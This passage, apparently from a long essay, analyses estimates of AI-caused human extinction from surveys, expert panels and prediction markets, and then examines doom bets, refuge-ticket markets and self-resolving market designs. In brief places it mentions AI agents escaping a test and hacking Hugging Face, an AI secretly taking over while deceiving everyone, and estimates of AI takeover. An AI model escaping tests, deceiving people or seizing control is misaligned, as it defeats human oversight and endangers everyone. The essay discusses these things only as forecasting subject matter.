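Answers about timing were even less stable. In the combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but don't reach a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, and they count this sort of inconsistency as evidence that the forecasts are not very accurate.

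The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a different survey of machine learning researchers, from 2019, in which the median was 2% and the mean was 7%.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the 5% figure would be too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, gives several reasons to doubt that this matters much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because extinction came up.

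Activists within the field do not account for the whole survey result. The best evidence is that the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought.

The 85% of experts who didn't respond could still change the median. On the main question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for the whole field would be below 5%. A gap of about nine percentage points between respondents and nonrespondents is plausible.

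Non-response could also have lowered the survey's median. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. The true median could easily be 2% or 3%, but non-response alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between the survey's median and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

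Selection matters far more when people attend because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. Some of the tenfold difference may come from the poll's format, which made people choose from ranges, and its wording, which asked about AI development continuing "unimpeded", but most of it probably comes from who attended.

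### Percentages, odds and round numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament described in the previous section, also asked 912 American college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The much lower estimates mentioned earlier came from a follow-up in which people from the same sample answered in odds. The institute first gave them ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the earlier question.

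The new answers are hard to take literally, because they imply that human extinction is fifty times less likely than one particular person being killed by lightning. Many people probably read down the list, decided that extinction seemed less likely than becoming president, and chose a smaller probability. In the original version, which gave no examples, people may have thought 1% was about the lowest answer they could give. Most people seem to have had no particular probability in mind before the question suggested a scale.

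The follow-up introduced the odds and the rare examples together, so it can't show which had more effect. Researchers could find out by giving a third group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%.

AI researchers use probabilities in their work and may be harder to sway. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly be attempts to write a tiny number. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, though by then they should have come across many examples of rare events.

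These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but they are less convincing against the possibility that 5% is a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about". *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans, found medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. People tend to choose these numbers when they haven't calculated anything. Taken literally, the medians imply that extinction is four times as likely in the second fifty years as in the first.

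Because respondents tend to answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same when opinions change. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. A year later, 38% did, and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%, but the median was still 5%. If another 2% of respondents had chosen 10% in 2022, that year's median would have been 10% instead of 5%.

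The tournament's participants may have been influenced in the same way. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The experts' final estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' estimate stayed much lower.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in March 2026, according to comments on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). In May 2026, that market's 49 traders put the chance that the median in the next survey would be above 5% at 69%.

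The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every few months. The panel includes a wider range of people than AI Impacts surveys. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks.

In May and June 2026 the panel gave forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the experts' medians, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

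| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The rows cannot be combined into one forecast using the 23% figure for rapid progress in the panel's first report. The figure looked like a probability, but it was the experts' estimate of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that the panel would split 23 to 77 would answer 23%, even if they thought rapid progress had no chance of becoming the majority view. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments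 on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Without that probability, we can only say that the panel's overall forecast is probably somewhere between the two rows. Even if progress is rapid, the experts see a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, while Manifold's price for AI killing everyone by then is five times as high. If a quarter of such catastrophes led to extinction, as the tournament's experts expected, the panel's 1% would imply about a 0.25% chance of extinction.

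The panel also passes a check that Manifold's traders and perhaps Metaculus's forecasters failed, which is that a catastrophe from any cause must be at least as likely as one from AI. Given rapid progress, the panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

Superforecasters on the panel put a 70% chance on an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. But they doubt that such harms will grow into something that kills nearly everyone. In a separate exercise in 2025, superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% for "P(doom)", a loose term for the chance that AI ends in disaster for humanity, by 2100. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, but that can't entirely explain its low figure, because superforecasters' estimate was still low in 2025.

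People who work on existential risk give very different estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit of leaders in the field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. These estimates are roughly what one would expect from people who chose their careers because they found the danger convincing, and the organizers invited many of them for the same reason. The 25% covers either outcome, not extinction alone, and one respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

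### Estimates by individual insiders

The most widely quoted recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who wrote in September 2026, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Outlook India, *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). This is his personal judgment, and Anthropic has not adopted it (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair criticism of how such figures spread, but it applies equally to a sceptic who says 0.1%. A policymaker who refuses to use any number still has to decide how much to spend on the risk. AI Impacts similarly defends its survey by arguing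 that people who decide whether to rush or regulate a technology are already acting on a guess.

*There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All* (Prediction Market Prof, 2026) questions the motives behind the warnings, arguing that AI companies need an excuse to cut their spending on data centres and that fear of extinction provides one. This may be a reason to discount what chief executives say, but it fits Hubinger less well, because Hubinger's post also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling an AI far smarter than people, which a company would not normally want to publicise.

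A bigger problem is that people with high estimates have more reason to announce them. An Anthropic researcher who puts the risk at 0.5% doesn't make the news. Hubinger's figure is evidence that a well-informed person can believe the risk is above 10%, but not evidence of what his colleagues believe.

One AI safety researcher recently put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, which is close to Hubinger's figure but includes extinctions that happen up to 300 years after the takeover.

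### The estimates side by side

The table below sorts the main estimates by annual hazard, calculated the same way as for Manifold's price earlier. All the group figures except Manifold's are medians.

| Source and date | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Reward | Estimate | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, June 2026 | 1,105 traders | AI wipes out humanity | 2030 | Mana, if anyone survives | 5% | 1.4% |
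| Hubinger, September 2026 | One researcher | AI kills all humans | 2036 | None | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% | 0.4% |
| Manifold, June 2026 | 814 traders | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | Mana, if anyone survives | 14% | 0.2% |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Outcome too distant to reward | 10% | 0.14% |
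| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 100 years | $50 for taking part | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tournament, October 2022 | About 30 AI experts | AI leaves under 5,000 people | 2100 | Prizes for predicting other forecasters | 3% | 0.04% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 76 forecasters | AI leaves under 5,000 people | 2100 | Score on the site | 2% | 0.03% |
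| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Outcome too distant to reward | 2% | 0.03% |
| Tournament, October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves under 5,000 people | 2100 | Prizes for predicting other forecasters | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines outdo humans at everything | None | $50 for taking part | 5% | None |

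The highest hazard is almost 300 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different events. Four of them concern nearly the same event, extinction by AI by 2100. They are 14% on Manifold, 3% among the tournament's experts, 2% on Metaculus and 0.38% among the tournament's superforecasters. The highest of these four is still 37 times the lowest.

The last column assumes that the danger is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids, but hardly anyone believes it about AI. The EA Forum account lists the tournament experts' separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which together imply an annual risk of about 0.003% before 2030, 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.04% after that. The 0.04% in the table is therefore about fourteen times the annual risk they expected before 2030.

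For people who expect the danger soon, the same calculation instead understates the near-term risk. The median respondent at the summit expected AI able to do over 90% of jobs by 2033. If such a person put 20 of the 25 percentage points of risk before 2040, the hazard would be 1.6% a year until then, slightly above Manifold's, and about 0.1% a year afterwards. The table's figure of 0.4% would be too low before 2040 and too high afterwards.

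Uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous at all has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that advanced AI carries a 5% risk of extinction every year, and a 90% chance that it carries none. The hazard this year is 0.5%. If humanity survives thirty years, the forecaster should think the dangerous case much less likely, and the hazard falls to about 0.12%. Someone who knew only the forecaster's estimate for 2100, about 10%, and assumed a constant hazard would calculate 0.14% a year and miss most of the danger in the next few years.

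This makes it risky to convert forecasts for 2100 into forecasts for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on the institute's panel have a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Many of them presumably expect little danger of extinction before then, while Hubinger expects a lot of it by 2036. Two people with such different timelines could give the same estimate of the risk by 2100 but estimates for 2030 that differ by a factor of ten.

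### Do markets and surveys agree on 5%?

Manifold's price and AI Impacts' median are both 5%, but the price covers the three and a half years from June 2026 to the start of 2030, while the main survey question has no deadline. The version with a 100-year deadline allows a rough comparison. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.18% for the period Manifold covers, so Manifold's price is about 27 times as high. If the yearly risk implied by Manifold's price stayed constant, the total risk over a century would be 76%.

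An even spread is unfair to the researchers if they expect the danger to arrive as soon as machines outdo humans at everything. In 2023 they gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so 20% by 2030 would be generous. Five per cent of 20% is 1%, and that assumes the disaster follows immediately. They would probably expect such machines sooner if someone asked them today, but even with a 50% chance by 2030 the figure would be 2.5%. (An early arrival might also be more dangerous than a late one, which would raise it somewhat.)

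The survey's 5% also includes outcomes that people would survive. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the fraction is low. If the fraction were half, each of these figures would be half as large.

Comparing a price with a median is a mistake in any case. In the logarithmic model from the first section, the price equals the average belief. If the researchers had traded with one another on the main question, with equal wealth and a way to collect their winnings, the price would have been their mean of 9%. In Manski's model, where traders stake everything, the price would have been between 10% and 25%, because 38% of the researchers gave at least 10% and only about one in ten gave 25% or more.

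So the survey's median and Manifold's extinction price have only the number 5% in common. Some of Manifold's traders may also have taken the number from the survey, which the press has quoted for years, and others may have settled on 5% for the same reason that survey respondents do. One automated account trading on Manifold's market about the next survey described 5% as a placeholder for "small but non-negligible". The 2024 median could turn out to be 10% after only a modest shift in opinion. The survey and the extinction price would then no longer match, although neither would have become less accurate.

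## Bets and markets designed to pay before the end

A bet on human extinction can give the pessimist money in advance, and a market can settle on something that happens while people are still alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since the bettor could never get paid. That is true of a bet that pays out after the event.

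### The optimist pays first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the $100 to spend beforehand.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of Caplan's bet, as written by Yudkowsky. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030. He also wins if the world looks normal then, even if an AI has secretly taken over and is deceiving everyone. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him. Nobody owes anything if everyone is dead, so the bet needs a referee only if people survive. Yudkowsky said, partly as a joke, that he hoped to save the world by using Caplan's record of never losing a public bet.

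Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side in two similar bets. The first was with Vasco Grilo, who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely and wanted more money to give to animal charities. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. In 2026 Caplan paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms as his bet with Yudkowsky, so Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation if humanity reaches 2030.

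All three bets promise the optimist double, but they run for different lengths of time. Let p be the probability of extinction before the deadline, T the number of years until repayment, and r the annual return, after inflation, that makes waiting for money worthwhile. A payment of 1 today is then equivalent to (1 + r)^T at the deadline. The pessimist repays 2 with probability 1 − p, so the bet is fair when

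2 × (1 − p) = (1 + r)^T

which gives a break-even probability of

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

A pessimist gains from the bet if they think extinction is more likely than this, and an optimist gains if they think it is less likely.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Repaid if humanity survives | Length | Optimist's annual return | Break-even if r is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
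| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | just under 4 years | about 19% | about 40% |

*Repayments and returns are in real terms.*

Caplan's two bets have identical terms but very different break-even probabilities, because at 5% a year money grows by a factor of 1.89 over thirteen years but only 1.21 over almost four. To break even, a pessimist needed to believe the annual hazard was about 0.5% for the 2017 bet and about 12% for the 2026 bet. Caplan called the second bet a much better deal for himself, but added that people who fear AI should see it as a much better deal for them too, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

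Over thirteen years, the break-even probability depends heavily on the real interest rate, r. For the 2017 bet, it is 35% if r is 2% and zero if r is 5.5%, because Caplan could then have doubled his money without betting. He described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The break-even probability isn't anyone's estimate of the risk. Grilo puts the chance of extinction at about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought humanity was "maybe 60% doomed". Both would have accepted a wide range of terms, and they chose double because Caplan and Yudkowsky had. The bet shows only that Colbourn put the risk above 40%, assuming that 5% is the right return for him and that he cared only about the money.

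It reveals even less about an optimist who would otherwise have invested the money. Extinction would make that investment worthless too, so the optimist only has to compare what the bet and the investment would pay if humanity survives. Doubling the money beats 5% a year in all three cases, however likely extinction is. Caplan came close to this point when he said he would have offered Yudkowsky the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The formula does apply to an optimist who would otherwise have spent the money immediately.

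### Is it just a loan?

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, thought Colbourn had made a bad bet. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Like the bet, a loan goes unpaid if everyone dies, so a pessimist who can borrow at 12% a year has no financial reason to bet at 21%, even if they are almost certain of extinction. Stein-Perlman concluded that the market for this bet is the market for four-year personal loans.

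Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 by January 2028, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet.

Grilo replied that a worried person should take the cheapest loans first and bet only when no better ones remain. This is sensible, but it means the terms a pessimist accepts depend on the cost of their next loan. The terms also depend on what the pessimist can earn on the money. Colbourn hoped to more than double his capital by the deadline if humanity survived. Someone who expects to do that can profit from borrowing money and repaying double, even if they think extinction is impossible.

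The same difficulty would affect a market in prepaid bets. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, describe a contract on whether a man called Bob is immortal. The buyer gets a dollar immediately and returns it if Bob dies. Ignoring interest, the contract's price should equal the probability that Bob is immortal. A contract on extinction could work the same way, with buyers returning the dollar if humanity survives to 2030. Caplan's terms amount to a price of 50 cents, because the pessimist gains 50 cents now and owes a dollar if humanity survives.

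At Manifold's price of 5%, a buyer in early December 2026 would net 95 cents and owe a dollar just over three years later. That is a loan at about 1.7% a year, which many people who don't fear AI would want. Their buying would push up the price until the loan was no longer a bargain.

Suppose traders want a return of 5% a year and think extinction by 2030 is 5% likely. A fair contract would pay the pessimist about 82 cents now in return for a dollar in 2030, an interest rate of 6.8% a year. Less than two percentage points of that rate come from the risk of extinction, and borrowers differ by more than that in how likely they are to repay. Yudkowsky once proposed a similar market but, according to a comment under Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, dropped the idea after Hanson pointed out how hard it is to separate the influences on an interest rate.

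### Setting money aside, defaulting and signalling

A pessimist who intends to repay may have to set money aside to do so, which can cancel out the benefit of getting money early. Suppose a pessimist has €30,000 and receives another €10,000 on Grilo's terms. If they set aside €20,000 for the repayment, they can spend €20,000 before the end, which is €10,000 less than they could have spent without the bet. One commenter therefore told Colbourn that he would do better to give his own money to PauseAI.

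Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of surviving. He could back a bet with those savings without cutting his spending before the deadline. A pessimist could also repay out of later earnings, or offer a house as security and go on living in it. Another commenter was willing to bet up to $10,000 if a house secured the repayment, but Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract.

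If the pessimist doesn't set money aside, the optimist risks a default. Someone who expects the world to end within four years has an incentive to spend everything and deal with the damage to their reputation in the unlikely event that they survive. A commenter considering similar bets thought this made it irrational for anyone to accept one in good faith. Colbourn replied that he valued his reputation more than the money, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was the attitude that had put humanity in danger.

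Grilo used the break-even calculation to decide whether to trust Colbourn. At a 5% return, Grilo needed at least a 60% chance of repayment, and he expected to receive about 90% of what Colbourn would owe him. Allowing for that shortfall lowers Grilo's break-even probability of extinction from 40% to 34%.

Colbourn made the bet mainly to signal how seriously he took the danger, and said it would be a success if it persuaded even one more person to worry as much as he did. He also thought a given sum would be worth far more to PauseAI in 2024 than twice that sum in 2028. He would have preferred to bet against someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, and offered to stake up to $250,000.

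One critic objected that bets made for publicity make it harder to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. This seems right about the probability Colbourn had in mind, because nobody can tell how much of the €10,000 premium he was paying for attention. But his willingness to pay it is still decent evidence that he was sincere.

Refusing to bet or borrow is weaker evidence than Caplan suggests. He thinks people who fear AI would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, yet he has never met one who claims to be doing so. *You can't really bet on doom* gives several reasons why they might not. Someone who bets on extinction by 2030 could lose because it happens in 2032 instead. Campaigners also need to look respectable, and remortgaging their homes to enjoy their final years could make them less persuasive to policymakers. The post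 adds that even people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending very little, though they have much better evidence that they will soon die.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson wanted an asset that would stay valuable for as long as possible as a disaster approached. In *Refuge Markets* he suggested tickets to a shelter, perhaps hidden in a mine and stocked with several years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would occupy it at all times. A ticket would entitle its owner to one of the amateur places for a particular period. If a disaster happened during that period, the owner would be inside, and the ticket would be worth far more than money.

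A refuge ticket avoids the payoff problem because the winner survives to enjoy the prize. It also has resale value, since its last owner gets a place in the refuge. The last buyer of a Yes share ends up with nothing, so earlier buyers can't count on reselling it.

The price of a refuge ticket would depend on many things besides the chance of disaster, including interest rates and how rich people are. Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a resort that offers an equally basic life without the protection, such as a cheap hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes measuring risk by the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket, so anything that affects both prices equally cancels out.

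A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose a stay in either place is worth 1 in normal times. In a disaster the resort ticket is worth nothing, while a place in the refuge is worth V. If the chance of a disaster is d, and a ticket holder has a chance h of getting in, a refuge ticket should cost

1 + h × V × d / (1 − d)

resort tickets. With a disaster risk of 0.1%, an even chance of getting in, and a place worth 1,000 ordinary stays, it would cost 1.5 resort tickets.

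Nobody knows V or h, so this price can't be converted into a probability, but it could still help compare policies. Hanson suggested tickets that are valid only if a government starts a particular programme, such as geoengineering to cool the climate. Suppose a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets if the programme goes ahead and 2 if it doesn't. The premium over a resort ticket is half as large with the programme. If V and h are the same in both cases, this means traders think the programme would halve the risk of disaster.

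Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, which is less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the scheme's full cost, so somebody would have to subsidise it to get the information and improve humanity's chance of survival.

One of Hanson's examples was a shelter ticket valid only if the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. A commenter objected that if such a break were coming, those in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson later answered that prices are useful as long as tickets have a substantial chance of being honoured, and that they mislead policymakers only if this chance depends on the policy. That works for geoengineering, which shouldn't affect the honesty of the people running the shelter. It is less convincing for the US-Russia ticket, because the crisis that made the shelter valuable would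 also make confiscation more likely.

A more basic problem for AI is that, as Fox points out, refuge tickets are relevant only to disasters that a shelter can survive, and only if the owner has time to reach it. An AI capable of killing everyone else could presumably also reach people sheltering in a mine. If traders became more worried about that kind of extinction, the price of refuge tickets, measured in resort tickets, would hardly change, because both would be worthless in that event. Refuge ticket prices would be more informative about pandemics and nuclear war.

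Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people rarely lose out in markets by underestimating such risks. His objection applies even where shelters work, because going without a ticket hurts someone only if a disaster happens, the refuges admit ticket holders and everyone outside fares worse. Traders could still profit from reacting quickly to news, since ticket prices would rise after a scare.

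### Markets that settle on a later report

Another approach is to stop waiting for the event and pay people for predicting what later, better-informed forecasters will report. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does this. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and each give a probability.
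2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last n traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone before them receives a score based on the final report.

If a trader changes the market's probability from q₀ to q, and the final report is f, the score is

f × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose a trader raises the market's probability of extinction from 5% to 10%. The trader scores +0.036 if the final report is 12% and −0.032 if it is 3%. On average, a trader scores best by reporting what they expect the final report to be.

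The same market could run on ordinary shares, using Hanson's logarithmic rule from the section on thin trading. When it closes, a Yes share pays the final probability instead of 0 or 1. Someone who had bought Yes at 5 cents would get 12 cents in the first case, perhaps within weeks and before any extinction.

Paying traders for agreement gives them two reasons to misreport their beliefs. A trader may exaggerate to influence later reports, because agreement on a confident answer earns a higher score than agreement on an uncertain one. If later traders can't see the report, the trader has a reason to hedge towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by placing at least n traders between each scored trader and the final report. If those traders all have information of their own, a misleading early report has little effect on the result.

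They prove that the gap between a trader's own belief and the final report they expect is at most

¼ × ((1 − η) / η − η / (1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^n

δ measures how informative each trader's evidence is, with zero meaning useless. η is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence that a trader might receive. If both are 0.1, it takes 52 traders to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. If δ falls to 0.01, it takes 538, about half the number of people who have ever traded on Manifold's extinction question. Evidence about extinction by AI probably has a low δ, since a world heading for disaster might look much like any other until late on. A gap of one percentage point is also a large error when the price is 5%.

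The market also has to stay open long enough for most traders to receive a score. If the organizer wanted to score 100 traders on average and pay flat fees to another 52, it would close the market with probability 1 in 152 after each report. Any given trader would then have about a 29% chance of getting the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues show that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. The proof rests on five assumptions:

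- Traders are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about one another.
- They would hold identical beliefs if they had identical information.
- Different pieces of evidence always lead to different beliefs, so others can work out what a trader knows from their report.
- Each trader's evidence is independent of everyone else's, once we know whether the event will happen.
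- Every trader has some useful evidence, but nobody has overwhelming evidence.

At least two of these fail for AI extinction. The sceptics and worried experts who spent eight weeks exchanging arguments ended up at 0.12% and 20%, so they didn't start from the same beliefs. People on both sides have also read many of the same essays, so traders' evidence is not fully independent.

Lasting disagreement could change what the market measures. Suppose three-quarters of the traders are sceptics who put the probability at 0.12%, the rest are worried people who put it at 20%, and neither group learns anything from the other. If the last trader reports honestly, the final report will average 5.1%. Traders in both groups would then do best by reporting 5.1%, even though neither group believes that number.

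Traders could also all repeat the same number, a weakness this design shares with reciprocal scoring. A trader who repeats the previous report scores zero, so the group earns more by reporting honestly. But no trader can profit by being the only one who stops repeating. If a market on extinction opened at 50%, the first trader could move it to 5%, the number people already associate with AI risk, and earn a good score if everyone else left it there.

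An organizer could reduce this danger by finishing with n trusted forecasters instead of stopping at random, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. The price would then be a forecast of what those people will conclude, so its accuracy would depend on their judgement. The proof shows only that, under ideal conditions, traders will report what they believe, and they might all be wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing the design on real people the most important next step. Tests of similar methods have so far given mixed results.

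### Betting on later opinion

A market could also settle on later opinion. Fox suggests betting on the odds that bettors will accept years from now, when the events are nearer and the evidence is presumably better. For example, a commenter on the post suggests naming twenty younger people whose judgement both sides respect and asking them in 2040 which kind of advanced AI they expect to arrive first. Similarly, the payout of a contract on extinction could be set by a chosen panel's average forecast at the start of 2028.

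Such a contract would leave out the risk of extinction before the panel meets. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 20%, with 5 of those 20 percentage points falling before 2028. If humanity reaches 2028, the remaining risk is 15 / 95, or 15.8%. The trader should pay 15.8 cents for the contract, not 20. An earlier meeting would reduce this bias, but the panel would have less new evidence.

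The choice of panel matters more than the bias. If the contract paid out according to Manifold's price in 2028, traders would have to forecast the distortions in that price as well as the risk. A named panel avoids this, but its members would have no more financial reason to be accurate than the respondents to an expert survey.

Fox and Hanson have a bet on whether the first AI to dominate humans will be based on copies of human brains. The loser will owe the value, at settlement, of $3,000 invested in American shares when they made the bet. This compensates the winner for waiting, because the stake grows at the market's rate. They will cancel the bet if its terms no longer make sense at settlement.

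### Betting on warning events

The remaining option is to bet on something that people would survive and that would raise or lower the chance of extinction. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. No money changes hands until then, so the bet relies on the bettors' reputations.

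The stakes imply a break-even probability of 20%, but the side betting on growth may need a higher one. If explosive growth made the winners so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to them, the break-even would be 33%. MacAskill may value the money differently because, if he wins, Moll will send it to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, where it might be especially useful in a year of explosive growth.

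The chance of explosive growth is only one part of a forecast of extinction. Suppose two people both give explosive growth a 20% chance, but one thinks it would lead to extinction half the time and the other 1% of the time. They would put the risk of extinction by this route at 10% and 0.2%. The sceptics and worried experts in the eight-week project disagreed mostly about how likely growth would be to lead to extinction, so a bet on growth would do little to settle their argument.

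Some bets don't depend on whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but doesn't know in which direction, and he wins $5,000 if the change is drastic enough. Caplan judges whether it is, so Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's honesty as well as his ability to pay.

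Armstrong prefers markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These happen repeatedly and leave survivors, so people who are too optimistic lose money as regularly as people who are too pessimistic. For AI, traders could bet on the number of incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. They might become very good at forecasting the number of escapes, but they would still have no record from which to learn what fraction of escapes could end in extinction.

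*Betting on AI risk* describes a hypothetical market in which banks sell catastrophe bonds in layers, with one layer for misuse of AI, another for biological disasters and a third for the collapse of society. The prices of successive layers would show how quickly traders think the risk falls as disasters get worse. But no layer could cover extinction, because the bank has to survive to pay.

Large bets on disasters might also encourage someone to cause one, as a commenter under Fox's post warned. Another replied that anyone can already bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists haven't funded themselves this way. This is somewhat reassuring about large public markets, but less so about a small market where a single laboratory accident would settle the contract.

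All of these bets also depend on the warning coming early enough. Fox notes that many bets on AI make sense only if it develops slowly, so that the winners have a few years to enjoy their money. If an AI went from apparently harmless to unstoppable within weeks, people who had bet on warning events would have nothing to collect, and the prices beforehand would have looked reassuring.

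## What interest rates say about expected extinction

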